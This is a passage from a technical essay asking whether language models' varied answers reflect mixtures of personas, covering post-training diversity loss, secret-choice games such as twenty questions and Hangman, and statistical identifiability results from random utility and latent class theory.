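In the broad version of this view, which fits base models best, the model spreads its probability over many different characters. Its answers should then often split on any question that divides those characters, these splits should shift a lot when the context hints at a different speaker, and answers in the same run should be strongly related. In the narrow version, post-training has removed most of these characters and left variants of one Assistant.

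In the two-persona example, if post-training raises the weight of persona X from 0.6 to 0.99, the share of A answers rises from 59% to 94%, and the correlation between two answers in the same run falls from 0.80 to about 0.14. This narrowing makes the remaining mixture much harder to detect. If a question still splits 60/40 after post-training, either the remaining variants of the Assistant disagree about it or a single Assistant answers it noisily.

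Several studies have found that answers become less varied after post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions on a story-writing benchmark. It labelled each story by content and calculated the entropy of the labels, which is higher when the stories are spread more evenly over different kinds. The instruction-tuned models had substantially lower entropy, and larger tuned models generally had less variety than smaller ones.

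*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked the loss of variety through the post-training stages of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release the intermediate versions and the training data. Across 13 models and 15 tasks, the same training method affected variety differently depending on the data that came before it. The loss was in the model's weights and did not depend on the model writing out its reasoning. If training examples are evidence about the Assistant, we would expect the data to have an effect, but many other theories also predict this.

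The clearest measurement of a choice split comes from *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which examined how models pick a number from a range of 30. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's choices were less evenly spread. One base model's most likely answer was 17, with a probability of 0.178. Its tuned version chose 15 with a probability of 0.993.

This is a problem for the idea that post-training only changes the weights of existing personas. An average can't be higher than its highest component, so the base model would have to contain a persona that picks 15 at least 99.3% of the time. That persona could have had a weight of at most 0.18, because 15 was less likely than 17 in the base model. Such a persona is possible, but it seems simpler that training created a habit of picking the middle of the range. Training also didn't just sharpen the base model's distribution,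 as lowering the temperature would, because 17 would then have remained the most likely choice.

The same study found that the base model's weights don't predict which number the tuned model will favour. Marks and colleagues allow for new behaviour in post-training, so this doesn't refute their theory, but the theory doesn't help much here. A model's choice of an arbitrary number may also be a poor guide to preferences about things a character could care about. The base and tuned models received differently formatted prompts, which could account for some of the difference.

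Similar doubts arise when models imitate survey respondents. According to *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), post-training seems to make models better at estimating how opinions divide in a population, but reduces the variety they need to answer like its members. One possible reason is that the Assistant now imitates each respondent, so all the answers pass through one character. The drop in variety also fits the study's simpler explanation, that post-training lowers the entropy of answers without any persona-level structure.

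### Whether the view rules anything out

The main objection to this view is that almost any set of answers can be written as a mixture of personas. With ten two-option questions, one can invent a persona for each of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers and weight it by the pattern's frequency. This mixture reproduces the data perfectly, even if the answers came from a single noisy chooser or from coin flips.

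The reply is that the view has content only if a few personas, with the same weights throughout, can explain the answers to many questions. Ten questions with two options each have 1,024 possible answer patterns, and an unrestricted distribution over those patterns has 1,023 free parameters. A mixture of two personas, with answers independent within each persona, has 21 parameters, one for the weights and ten answer probabilities for each persona. It would be a real discovery if this 21-parameter mixture predicted how often every pattern occurs.

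Fixed weights would also leave a visible trace in the splits themselves. If personas X and Y were as decisive on every question as in the earlier example, the share of A would always be close to one of four values:

- 95% if both favour A
- 59% if only X does
- 41% if only Y does
- 5% if neither does

A question on which the model chose A 75% of the time would not fit this pattern. Real personas presumably care more about some questions than others, and having more characters allows more possible shares, so the clusters would be less distinct. But if the shares spread smoothly from 0 to 100%, a small set of decisive characters is unlikely. This happened with the investment menus, where the log-odds kept changing with the gap between the portfolios.

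A defender of this view can always explain away contrary evidence by saying that the weights on the personas change with the question. The question is part of the context, so one about tax might bring out an accountant and one about gambling a daredevil. This is plausible, and the averaging formula allows it, but if the weights can change freely with every question, the view can explain any set of answers. A fair test has to estimate the personas and their weights from one set of questions, then hold them fixed to predict the answers to another, which is roughly what fitted mixture models attempt.

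Even a successful test would not show when a run acquires its persona. Andreas points out that a model doesn't begin a text committed to any set of beliefs. Information about the speaker enters gradually, partly by chance, as the model samples each token. Before the first revealing token, the run may have only weights over possible characters, like a game of twenty questions in which the answerer hasn't chosen an object.

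## The view that nothing is chosen until it is written

On a third view of choice splits, a choice exists only once the model samples the text that states it. Before that there are only probabilities, which are the same in every run. The most important fact about the splits, on this view, is that when a hundred runs start from the same prompt, nothing marks one in advance as the cautious persona's run and another as the bold persona's. Much of this view follows from how standard language models work, without any experiment.

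### The same text gives the same state

The argument has five steps:

1. A model's parameters stay the same from one run to the next.
2. Before each token, the network computes its internal state, and from that the probabilities of the next token, using only the parameters and the tokens in the context.
3. Two runs with the same text so far are therefore in the same state and have the same probabilities.
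4. Only the random draw of the next token can separate them.
5. So no run can hold a persona of its own until its text differs from that of the other runs.

Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, put this formally. If X₁, …, Xₜ are the tokens so far and Y is the model's output, then

State = f(X₁, …, Xₜ)

H(Y | X₁, …, Xₜ) − H(Y | State, X₁, …, Xₜ) = 0

where H is entropy. The second line means that for someone who already has the text, inspecting the state doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the output. All the information in the state came from the text.

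The title of their paper claims more than this proves. They define a "thought" as hidden information that influences the output and isn't a deterministic function of the visible input, and they explicitly exclude character traits and personal bias. A model could therefore have a strong, stable character but no thoughts in their sense, as long as the character is the same in every run with the same text. The proof rules out only a persona that differs between runs before their texts differ.

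That still matters for much of the evidence on choice splits. In the single-letter comparisons by Mazeika and colleagues, for example, all ten runs of a prompt were in the same state until the model wrote the letter. If six runs gave A and four gave B, the model had the same leaning in all ten, so it would be wrong to say that it preferred A in six of them.

Outside experiments, contexts are rarely identical. A system may insert the date or the user's name, and a persona could in principle depend on such details. Small numerical differences between machines also make the third step slightly inexact, though it is hard to see how they could encode a persona.

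Even if the seed for the computer's random numbers fixes the whole conversation in advance, the network has not already made a choice, because it has no access to the seed. Jahrens and Martinetz point out that changing "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" may produce a different answer with the same seed. A real choice would not change with such a small difference in wording.

### Twenty questions and a secret choice

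Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the view with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes/no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, which couldn't happen if it had picked one at the start. They suggest that personas work the same way, with each reply ruling out only the characters that wouldn't have given it.

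Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a controlled version on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimental software inserted that reply itself, asked which option the model had chosen, and read the probabilities of the ten answers from the logits. The probability was spread across the ten options.

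In a second condition, the prompt stated that the secret choice was index 8, and the models gave about 99.9% of the probability to 8. In a third, the model sampled a choice and the software put it into the conversation. The model's later answers favoured that choice in about 99% of cases.

The spread in the first condition is more informative than the model's unsurprising ability to repeat a number from its prompt, because the same-state argument doesn't predict the spread. The argument implies that every run has the same probabilities, but all of the probability could be on one option. The tuned model that picked 15 with a probability of 0.993 would probably name 15 in nearly every run of such a game. It would seem to have kept a secret, but the consistency would come from a habit stored in its parameters. Gemma and Qwen had no such favourite that could be mistaken for a choice.

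Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for cases where researchers treat a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. Luo and colleagues had earlier asked models about a secret at several points in a conversation and interpreted the changing answers as changes in an internal belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the context contained no choice, and almost none when it did. So drift can occur without a changing belief when a model is asked repeatedly about a choice that never existed.

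The models' explanations also matched whichever option had come up, so they may be unreliable evidence that a persona produced the choice. If a model happens to sample the gamble and then describes itself as adventurous, the adventurous persona may have appeared only after the answer.

### Guessing a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for numerical evidence that a model had committed to a choice. They asked a model to think of an integer from 1 to n, inserted a reply in which it claimed to have done so, and asked, "Is the number you're thinking of i?" They asked about each value of i 200 times, in separate runs, and tested 17 models.

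Suppose a player picks the number x with probability P(x), keeps it in mind and answers honestly. Whatever x is, exactly one of the n questions has the answer "yes". So the probabilities of "yes" add up to 1:

Σᵢ P(yes to i) = Σₓ P(x) × (number of questions to which x is the answer) = Σₓ P(x) = 1

This holds even if the player has favourite numbers, provided that the question doesn't influence the choice. With n = 10, the sums for some of the models were as follows:

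| Model | Sum of "yes" shares |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 1.195 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.465 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |

Seven of the 17 models had a sum of exactly 0, meaning they answered "no" for every number in every run. For o1-mini, Huang and colleagues report a sum of −0.005, which is impossible because frequencies can't be negative. One "yes" in 200 runs contributes 0.005, so the minus sign may be a misprint.

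A sum far from 1 shows that the model isn't answering honestly about a number it has in mind, but a sum near 1 isn't enough to show that it is. The August version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 for the numbers 1 to 10, which is within sampling error of 1. This seems to be a coincidence, because its sum was 2.18 for 1 to 3, 2.025 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. At a temperature of 0.1, its sum for 1 to 10 was 0.985, but nearly all of that came from saying "yes" to 7 in 89.5% of runs. A habit of favouring 7 can produce a sum near 1 without a fresh choice in each run.

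Even a model that said "yes" to each of the ten numbers independently with probability 0.1 would pass. If someone asked it about all ten in one run, it would say "yes" exactly once in only 39% of runs, never in 35%, and at least twice in 26%. The sum can't show this because it uses only one answer per run.

The game measures how well a model imitates a player who has chosen a number, which is slightly different from what Huang and colleagues take it to measure. A predictor that had learned exactly how honest human players answer would say "yes" to 7 as often as people have 7 in mind. Its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers would add up to 1, so it would pass without having a number. The sums of 0 therefore show that those models imitate such a player badly. It already follows from the same-state argument that they hold no number of their own for each run. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation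 of the zeros, which is that a guess from 1 to 10 is usually wrong, so a model that strongly favours the likelier answer will always say "no".

In a longer game, Huang and colleagues told a model to think of an object, then asked up to 250 questions comparing its volume, length, weight, density or hardness with those of other objects. They stopped when no object on their list fit all the answers. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself after 41.43 questions on average and completed none of its 200 games. GPT-4o lasted 74.55 questions on average and completed 13.5% of its games.

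These contradictions are weaker evidence than they seem that the model hasn't chosen an object. When the researchers told GPT-4o at each step what its object was and also gave it the correct rankings, the average rose only to 87.81 questions, and the model still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Many of the contradictions must therefore have another cause, perhaps difficulty making the comparisons.

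Consistent answers also don't show that a model made a choice. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) asked models to pick a secret word from a list of 80 to 100 and answer at most 20 questions about it. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradictions in 95.5% of games, and the cheaper Flash-Lite in 82.5%. A player can avoid contradictions without ever picking a word by checking each new answer against the earlier ones.

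### What written reasoning changes

Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, usually where the user can't see it in full. If a model writes "my word is GALAXY" in its reasoning, that run now contains a choice that other runs may not share. The choice is hidden from the user but still written, so this is consistent with the view. Shanahan and colleagues likewise noted that a chatbot playing twenty questions could record its object in a hidden monologue.

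How long the choice lasts depends on what happens to the reasoning. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports a game played on 25 November 2025 in which Gemini 3's reasoning summary gave the secret word as GALAXY. When the user then asked whether the word contained an A, the summary for the next turn gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini answered no.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a host who sees only the public conversation can't guarantee correct answers. Suppose the board shows six blanks, so that GALAXY and JUNGLE both fit. If the player guesses A, the right answer is "yes" for GALAXY and "no" for JUNGLE. Because the public conversation is the same in both cases, the host has the same probability of saying "yes" in both, and so can't be certain of answering correctly in both.

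The proof only works if the secret varies between runs. A model that always chose "planet" as its secret word could answer every question correctly without any private memory, because its parameters would supply the word each time. GPT-OSS 120B partly resembles such a model, since it revealed "planet" more often than any other word. The same reasoning applies to personas. The parameters can supply a fixed character shared by all runs, but a character specific to one run has to be stored somewhere else.

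To test for a stored secret, Baldelli and colleagues let each game run for four turns and then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether the word was one of five candidates, all consistent with the game so far and including the revealed word. A model passed if it had not leaked the word earlier and said "yes" only to the one it revealed. They ran a similar test in which the model played a patient with a secret medical condition. With 50 games for each combination, the pass rates were these:

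| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Diagnosis, reasoning discarded | Diagnosis, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

In Hangman, keeping the reasoning accounted for nearly all of the difference in performance. It helped less in the diagnosis game, and hardly at all for Qwen3 32B, so having the choice in the context doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. In most cases, a short private note that a separate step rewrote after each turn worked about as well as the full reasoning. Qwen3 235B passed every Hangman game with such a note.

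Huang and colleagues tested models with a magic trick. They asked each model to think of four numbers, then to duplicate, move and discard numbers over several turns. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last number left always equals one set aside earlier. The best model without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 (405B), got matching numbers in 39 of 150 trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, did so in all 150. It could pick the numbers at the end and work through the whole routine in a single reply, so it didn't have to keep anything from earlier turns.

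Whether a choice made in reasoning survives to the next turn now depends on the model and its settings. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes the older practice, in which o3 and o4-mini lose their reasoning after each turn. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, some models can now carry forward the available reasoning from all earlier turns if the developer chooses that setting. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and several newer models as keeping earlier reasoning by default. Earlier Opus and Sonnet models drop it by default, but developers can override either default.

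Anyone looking for personas therefore has to record whether a system keeps the model's reasoning between questions. A model might describe itself as cautious in its reasoning and answer accordingly, but no longer have that description when it answers the second question. Two answers from the same run could then look unrelated even though a persona influenced the first.

Experiments that alter an earlier part of the conversation are also becoming harder to run on some commercial systems. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, new accounts can no longer edit the messages around a block of reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models. The company introduced the rule to stop others from training models on Claude's output, but it may also hinder researchers who want to change a first answer, leave the reasoning in place and see how this affects the second answer.

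### The reply from the mixture view

A defender of persona mixtures can accept the whole same-state argument, because the earlier averaging formula requires only that the answers have the same probabilities as if the model drew a persona at the start of each run. The model does not have to actually draw one.

One way to generate two answers from the mixture of personas X and Y is to draw a persona and let it answer both questions. Another is to sample the answers in turn without drawing a persona. The model answers A to the first question with probability 0.59. It then answers A to the second with probability 0.92 if its first answer was A, and 0.12 if it was B. Both procedures produce the pairs of answers in the shares given earlier for the two-persona mixture.

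This works for any number of questions. If w(k) is the weight of persona k and a₁, …, aₙ are the answers, the two procedures agree whenever

p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × … × p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁) = Σₖ w(k) × p(a₁ | k) × … × p(aₙ | k)

The left side of the equation describes how a language model generates answers one at a time, each based on the text so far, while the right side describes a population of characters. A model can satisfy the equation exactly without ever drawing a persona. In that case, it is impossible to tell the two procedures apart from completed conversations, no matter how many are collected.

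As explained earlier, training pushes a model towards such an average over speakers. Jahrens and Martinetz regard this as a defect, because the model has no single speaker until the text determines one. They propose adding a random vector at the start of each conversation and training the model to make the same unspoken choices whenever it receives the same vector. Such a model could have a specific persona in each run before it wrote anything.

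A researcher could test for a stored persona by copying a conversation after the first answer, say A, and asking the second question in each of 100 copies. If the run had a stored persona, about 95 copies would answer A if that persona was X, and about 5 if it was Y. If the model had only the text to go on, about 92 copies would answer A in every run where the first answer was A. We can already expect the second result from a standard model with no hidden reasoning, because of its architecture.

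So the two sides can agree about whether a persona is present before the first word and still disagree about the joint distribution of the answers, meaning how often each combination of answers occurs within a run. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti gives conditions under which a sequence of answers has the same distribution as a mixture. Whether a model's answers have such a distribution is an empirical question, and it depends partly on their coupling, which is how much changing one answer shifts the next.

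The games give some reason to doubt that a model can keep up a whole character, since several models couldn't even imitate a person with a number in mind, which might seem easier. But a model might be much better at staying cautious than at remembering a number it never wrote down. A secret number has no connection with anything else the person says, whereas caution shows in many of a cautious person's sentences, and the training data contain a great many examples of it.

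## What can be inferred from single answers and from repeated ones

The number of answers in each run matters more than the number of runs for learning about a persona mixture. With one answer per run, very different explanations of a model's choices can produce identical data, and more single-answer runs will not tell them apart. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Economists and statisticians worked out most of the relevant results before language models existed.

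### One answer per run

Suppose a model chooses between pairs of three options, A, B and C, with each comparison in a fresh run. In half of the runs it follows the ranking A-B-C, and in the other half C-B-A, always without error. It will then pick A over B, B over C, and A over C 50% of the time each. A model with no preferences that flips a fair coin for every answer gives the same three figures. If the three answers come from separate runs, both models also produce cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, 25% of the time.

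Offering all three options at once does separate these two models. B is in the middle of both rankings, so the first model never picks it, while a model choosing at random picks it a third of the time.

But a larger menu can't distinguish the persona mixture from a chooser that randomly picks one of the two rankings for each question. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, treats the mixture and this chooser as interpretations of the same mathematics, since both produce choice shares from a probability distribution over rankings. We can infer at most this distribution from single answers. We can't tell from them whether a ranking lasts for a whole run, as a persona's would.

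### When choice shares fit a distribution over rankings

Block and Marschak (1959) showed in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* that, under certain conditions, choice shares can come from randomly varying utilities exactly when they can come from a probability distribution over rankings. Adding independent noise to every score and sorting the totals produces a random ranking, so the independent-noise utility model belongs to the same family as the random preference model.

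They also introduced the quantities now used to test whether such a distribution exists. For an option x on a menu S, with P(x | T) as the share of x on menu T,

q(x, S) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × P(x | T), summed over every menu T that contains S

If a distribution over rankings exists, q(x, S) is the total weight of the rankings that put x above everything else on the menu and below everything that isn't on it. With three options, for example,

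q(A, {A,B}) = P(A | {A,B}) − P(A | {A,B,C})

is the weight of the ranking C-A-B. For the model that chooses at random, this is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the other five rankings also get 1/6 each. So choosing at random is indistinguishable, from single answers, from a uniform mixture of all six rankings. For the mixture of A-B-C and C-B-A, it is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, as it should be.

According to Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, Falmagne proved that the shares fit some distribution over rankings if and only if none of these quantities is negative.

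The shares fail this test whenever adding an option to a menu raises another option's share. With three options, that is the only way to fail, but with four or more, some of the quantities can be negative even if no option's share ever rises. For example, if a model picks A over B 60% of the time, but picks A 80% of the time when C is added, the ranking C-A-B would need a weight of −0.2. This may have happened with the investment menus described earlier, where adding a portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed Gemma 4's odds between them by a factor of about 15. One of the original two portfolios must have gained share unless the added one attracted a large share of the choices.

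Such a result counts equally against a single chooser with independent noise and a persona mixture with fixed weights, because both imply a distribution over rankings. The test can therefore refute both accounts but can't support one over the other.

### Different personas with identical shares

More than one distribution over rankings may fit the data equally well. For three options, Block and Marschak showed that the distribution is unique if the data include choices from the full menu as well as from pairs. This is plausible because there are then as many free choice shares as unknowns. The three pairs give three free shares and the full menu gives two more, for a total of five. The six rankings have weights that must add up to 1, so only five of the weights are free. Pairs alone give three shares for those five unknowns.

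With four options, uniqueness fails even if the data cover every possible menu. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, sets out a counterexample by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, which compares two populations:

- Half of the first population has the ranking A-B-C-D and half has B-A-D-C.
- Half of the second population has the ranking A-B-D-C and half has B-A-C-D.

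The two populations share no ranking, yet their choice frequencies are the same for every menu. If a menu contains exactly one of A and B, everyone picks that option. If it contains both, choices split 50/50 between A and B. The only remaining comparison is C against D, which also splits 50/50.

For example, let A be a donation to a hospital, B a donation to a school, C a pay cut and D a longer commute. In the first population, the personas that favour the hospital prefer the pay cut to the longer commute. In the second, they prefer the longer commute. Asking about both pairs in the same run would distinguish the two populations, but single answers can't, because they don't show which preferences go together.

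Turansick proves that uniqueness fails essentially only when two rankings in the mixture have the same set of options at the top but order both that set and the remaining options differently. The two rankings can then swap their orderings of the remaining options without changing any choice share.

Such pairs of rankings become very hard to avoid as the number of options grows. Chambers and Turansick (2024), in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice*, show that if a researcher restricts the rankings in advance so that their weights are always identifiable, the list can contain at most

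(n − 2) × 2^(n−1) + 2

rankings of n options. This is one more than the number of free shares in a complete set of menus. For five options the limit is 50 of the 120 possible rankings, and for nine it is 1,794 of 362,880, so the researcher has to rule out more than 99.5% of them before looking at any data. With pairwise choices among 500 outcomes, as in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, the permitted fraction is effectively zero.

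Assumptions about the personas can ensure that only one mixture fits the choice shares, and some are reasonable for narrow subjects. One is that the personas form a line, perhaps from most cautious to boldest, along which any two options change places in the rankings at most once. Such a line can contain at most 11 rankings of five options, and the choice shares determine their weights. This assumption may fit attitudes to risk, but it fits poorly when characters differ on politics, diet and money all at once.

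One could also assume that every persona maximises expected utility, meaning that it values a gamble by the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choice shares then determine the whole distribution of preferences. Lin gives a short proof that compares one gamble with many slightly altered versions of it. Each share gives the fraction of the population for whom a particular weighted sum of utilities is below a threshold, and these fractions, taken over every weighted sum and threshold, determine the joint distribution of utilities.

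But uniqueness depends heavily on the assumption. It still holds if choosers can also dislike disappointment. In a similar theory, weighted expected utility, it holds for gambles over three prizes but fails for four or more.

*Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) shows that choice shares can be consistent with a population of expected-utility maximisers even if nobody in the population is one, so a good fit does not establish that individuals maximise expected utility. Lin suggests observing several choices by each individual. In one case with three prizes, the joint pattern of three pairwise choices determines the distribution of preferences, while single choices do not.

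### Repeating one question

In the simplest version of this idea, every run contains the same question more than once. Suppose each run's persona picks A with probability p, where p varies between runs with mean m. Suppose also that answers are independent once the persona is fixed, an assumption known as local independence. Then the probability of two A's is the average of p², written E(p²), and the covariance between the answers is

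E(p²) − m² = Var(p)

A single answer has variance m(1 − m), so

correlation between two answers = Var(p) / [m(1 − m)]

The denominator splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The first part is variation between personas, and the second is randomness within each persona. For the two personas from the earlier example, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 and weights 0.6 and 0.4, the parts are 0.1944 and 0.0475. The correlation of 0.80 therefore means 80% of the variance comes from differences between personas. A researcher can estimate this percentage from just two answers per run, without knowing how many personas there are.

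The estimate needs many runs when a persona is rare. If persona Y had a weight of 0.01, as in the earlier example of post-training, 500 runs would contain about six in which both answers were B. A single chooser with the same overall share of A would produce about two such runs.

Two answers per run also don't show how often each persona picks A. Suppose 54% of runs use a persona that always picks A, and the other 46% use one that picks A about 12% of the time. Up to rounding, this gives the same frequencies of AA, AB, BA and BB as the original mixture. A third answer distinguishes the two mixtures, because exactly two of the three answers are A in 8.4% of runs under the original mixture and in 1.7% under the alternative.

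If K classes answer one yes/no question, identifying their answer probabilities and weights takes at least 2K − 1 answers per run. The K answer probabilities and K − 1 free weights make 2K − 1 unknowns. Under local independence, the order of the answers carries no information, so n answers per run give only the proportions of runs with 0, 1, ..., n yeses. These n + 1 proportions sum to 1, so only n of them are free.

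With two classes, three answers are enough, and the calculation is short. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the probabilities that the first answer, the first two and all three are A. In the example they are 0.59, 0.5425 and 0.5145. If the personas' probabilities have sum s and product r, then both satisfy

p² = s·p − r

Averaging this over the personas, and then doing the same after multiplying it by p, gives

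m₂ = s·m₁ − r

m₃ = s·m₂ − r·m₁

The solution is

s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = 0.1944 / 0.1944 = 1

r = s·m₁ − m₂ = 0.0475

The equation p² − p + 0.0475 = 0 has roots 0.95 and 0.05, and the weight of persona X is (0.59 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.6. For K classes, the same method uses an equation of degree K and the first 2K − 1 moments.

The calculation finds two personas because it assumes that there are two. Here is a mixture of three classes with the same three moments:

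- 47.4% of runs always give A.
- 32.9% of runs always give B.
- 19.6% of runs give A with probability 0.59, independently each time.

Three answers per run are not enough to distinguish a mixture of two slightly unreliable personas from a mixture of two perfectly reliable ones and a noisy chooser. Four answers are enough to distinguish these particular mixtures, because two A's and two B's occur in 1.4% of runs under the first and 6.9% under the second. Identifying an arbitrary mixture of three classes requires five answers per run.

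### Asking different questions

Asking different questions is usually more informative than repeating one, because personas that agree about one thing may disagree about another. A latent class model gives each class its own probability of "yes" on every question. The parameter count from the earlier ten-question example generalises to J yes/no questions and K classes. The answer patterns have 2^J − 1 free proportions, and the model has K − 1 free weights and K × J answer probabilities.

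In *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, Song and Hong (2026) classified one million fictional Korean characters by whether their descriptions mentioned five kinds of digital activity. Five yes/no items have 32 possible combinations of answers, which give 31 free proportions. A model with six classes needs 35 parameters, so the data can't identify it, however many descriptions there are. A model with five classes needs 29, only two fewer than the number of free proportions. Song and Hong mainly compared models with one to four classes and used the five-class model only as an auxiliary check.

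A model may not be identifiable even when there are more free proportions than parameters. Leo Goodman described a model with three classes and four yes/no questions, which has 14 parameters for 15 free proportions. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) point out in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that the set of distributions this model can produce has only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameters typically fit the same data.

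A better guide is a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three questions, which may have any number of possible answers. For each question, make a table in which each row gives one class's answer probabilities. The table's Kruskal rank, I, is the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent, meaning that none of the rows is a weighted sum of the others. If every class has a positive weight and

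I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2K + 2

then the data determine the weights and all the answer probabilities. The names of the classes remain arbitrary. With only two questions, two or more classes never have a unique solution of this kind.

A yes/no question has a Kruskal rank of 2 if no two classes have the same probability of "yes". Three such questions have a total rank of 6, which is exactly enough for two classes. For more classes, Allman and colleagues combine questions, for example by treating two yes/no questions as one with four possible answers. Five questions in groups of two, two and one can have ranks of 4, 4 and 2, and the total of 10 is enough for four classes. In general, K classes need at most 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 yes/no questions, where the brackets mean rounding up.

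| Number of classes | Answers needed to one repeated question | Different yes/no questions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 7 |
| 16 | 31 | 9 |

The figures for different questions hold for almost all parameter values. One exception is when two personas give every answer with the same probabilities, in which case a researcher can estimate only their combined weight. If two personas answer almost alike, telling them apart takes an enormous number of runs. A researcher therefore needs questions on which the suspected personas clearly disagree. The results also assume that K is known, and Allman and colleagues don't consider how to find it.

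A hidden Markov model can represent a persona that changes during a run, as it could under the router view. In this model, the persona is an unobserved state that can change at random from one answer to the next, and each answer depends only on the current state. If there are K states, the switching follows a fixed rule, and the same yes/no question is repeated throughout the run, the joint distribution of 2K − 1 consecutive answers is generally enough to identify both the answer probabilities and the switching rates.

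### De Finetti's theorem

All these calculations start by assuming that hidden classes exist. De Finetti's theorem starts from the answers. A sequence of answers is exchangeable if its joint probability doesn't depend on their order, so that A, A, B is exactly as likely as A, B, A or B, A, A. The theorem says that if an infinite sequence is exchangeable, it has the same distribution as a mixture of independent sequences. For answers that are either A or B, this means

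P(a particular sequence with k A's and n − k B's) = E[pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

where p is drawn once and then kept for the whole sequence.

This doesn't imply that there is more than one persona, since p could have the same value every time, as it would for a single noisy chooser. If p has two likely values, there are in effect two personas, and if it varies smoothly, there is a continuous range of them. Under the theorem, whether the choices reflect noise or personas depends on the distribution of p.

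Exchangeable answers are guaranteed to fit a mixture only if the sequence can be extended indefinitely while staying exchangeable. Suppose a model always gives one A and one B in random order, perhaps as a way of balancing its answers. These two answers are exchangeable, but their correlation is −1. No mixture can produce this, because the covariance between answers would equal Var(p), which is never negative. The pair therefore can't be part of an infinite exchangeable sequence. A clearly negative correlation between repeated answers is evidence against any persona mixture with local independence.

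The theorem also doesn't show that anything drew p at the start. A model without personas could become more likely to repeat an answer each time it gives it. For example, it could start with a weight of 0.1475 on A and 0.1025 on B, choose each answer with probability proportional to its weight, and add 1 to the weight of the answer it chose. Its first answer would be A with probability 0.59. Its second would be A with probability 0.92 after an A and 0.12 after a B, as in the two-persona example.

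This process, known as a Pólya urn, is exchangeable, so it has the same distribution as a mixture in which each run has a fixed p, usually close to 0 or 1. It differs slightly from the mixture of two personas. After one A and one B, the next answer is A with probability 0.51 in the urn and 0.59 with the two personas. But no set of transcripts could distinguish the urn from a continuous range of personas with the right distribution, so a model that tends to repeat its earlier answers can produce exactly the same distribution of transcripts as one that has a fixed persona in each run.

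Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, stress that the hidden quantity in de Finetti's theorem is entirely a function of the infinite sequence. Here, p is the long-run share of A's. A run could therefore have a well-defined p in this sense even if nothing inside the model represented it before the answers appeared, which fits the view that the model makes no choice until it writes the answer.

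Whether the theorem applies to a language model depends on what the sequence consists of. Tokens aren't exchangeable, because rearranging the words of a sentence usually ruins it. Ye and Namkoong instead expect whole question-and-answer pairs to be exchangeable. This is reasonable if a researcher draws the questions at random from one pool, but not if each conversation moves from small talk to life-and-death questions.

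The usual design of a language model does not guarantee exchangeability either. Current models are transformers, which normally receive information about each token's position, so the order of earlier answers can affect the next one. Ye and Namkoong tried several ways of making small transformers ignore order, including shuffling the training data. Changing which earlier items the network could use for each prediction worked best.

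For ordinary text, exchangeability is at best an approximation. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) argue that the approximation is reasonable for a document's topics, which depend little on word order, but not for its grammar. A persona's opinions might resemble topics in this respect.

The theory works best for networks trained on data that come from a mixture. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, study transformers trained on sequences generated by drawing a hidden task and then producing symbols according to it. An ideal network would predict by averaging over the possible tasks, exactly as the earlier formula averages over personas, but a trained network only approximates this.

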